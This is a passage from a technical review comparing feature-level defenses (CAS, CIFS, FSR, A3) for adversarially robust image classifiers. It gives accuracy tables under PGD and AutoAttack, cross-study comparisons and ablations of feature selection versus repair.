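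| CAS | Developers of CIFS | 86.73% (+2.17) | 45.29% (−1.33) | 42.70% (−1.30), reduced version |
| CAS | Developers of FSR | 85.78% (+0.76) | 50.42% (+2.20) | 44.23% (+0.12) |
| CAS | Developers of A3 | 82.45% (−2.59) | 50.02% (+0.90) | 43.40% (−0.88) |
| CIFS | Its developers | 83.86% (−0.70) | 51.23% (+4.61) | 46.20% (+2.20), reduced version |
| CIFS | Developers of FSR | 79.87% (−5.15) | 49.80% (+1.58) | 43.94% (−0.17) |
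| CIFS | Developers of A3 | 80.62% (−4.42) | 51.30% (+2.18) | 43.65% (−0.63) |
| FSR | Its developers | 81.46% (−3.56) | 52.47% (+4.25) | 46.41% (+2.30) |
| FSR | Developers of A3 | 82.78% (−2.26) | 51.45% (+2.33) | 45.92% (+1.64) |
| A3 | Its developers | 84.37% (−0.67) | 58.66% (+9.54) | 47.28% (+3.00) |

The A3 comparison also covers CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, a WideResNet-34-10, TRADES and MART, for 18 combinations of dataset, network and training method. Under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS both scored below the baseline in all 18, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. FSR improved on the baseline in 14, but its average gain was only 0.2 points. A3 was ahead in all 18, by an average of 2.3 points. A3's developers had an interest in their own module looking best, but other studies also found that CAS and CIFS perform poorly under AutoAttack.

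Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) re-tested FSR on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10 in *Harmonizing Feature Maps*. FSR barely changed accuracy under PGD, from 55.08% to 55.11%, raised it from 51.69% to 52.35% under AutoAttack, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. They also noticed that FSR's attention maps spread into irrelevant parts of some example images, and attributed this to its reuse of non-robust features.

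Their baseline was an adversarial training method that uses a validation set to decide which checkpoint to keep. It scored 51.69%, about the same as A3's 51.62% on the same architecture and dataset, although the baseline in the A3 study scored only 48.18%. Better-tuned training may therefore help as much as the module does. This comparison is rough because the studies used different training settings, and some of Zhang and colleagues' attacks may have been weak. In their tests, a network with no adversarial training kept 13.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, when such networks usually fall to almost zero.

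### Selecting features compared with repairing them

CAS and CIFS use an initial class prediction to select relevant features, so their selection is least reliable on images where an attack is succeeding. A wrong selection can remove the evidence needed to correct the prediction. A wrong mask in FSR does less harm because the original features still pass through.

Kim and colleagues compared selection and repair by retraining FSR with one stage missing. Under AutoAttack, deleting the non-robust values without repairing them raised accuracy from 44.11% to 44.96%. Repairing the whole feature map without separating it first gave 45.47%, and the complete method gave 46.41%. Repair worked better than deletion, but it also added layers to the network. Training a network with the same extra layers but without the separation and repair losses would show how much of the gain comes from the network's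 larger size.

The A3 results are also slight evidence against deletion. Deleting the selected channels gave 46.55% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.72% for leaving them unchanged and 47.28% for weakening them. Training with the module accounted for 2.4 of the 3.0 points gained, more than what the module did to these channels at test time. Switching the module off after training would keep most of the gain and make the network easier to evaluate, because an attacker would no longer have to get past a mask.
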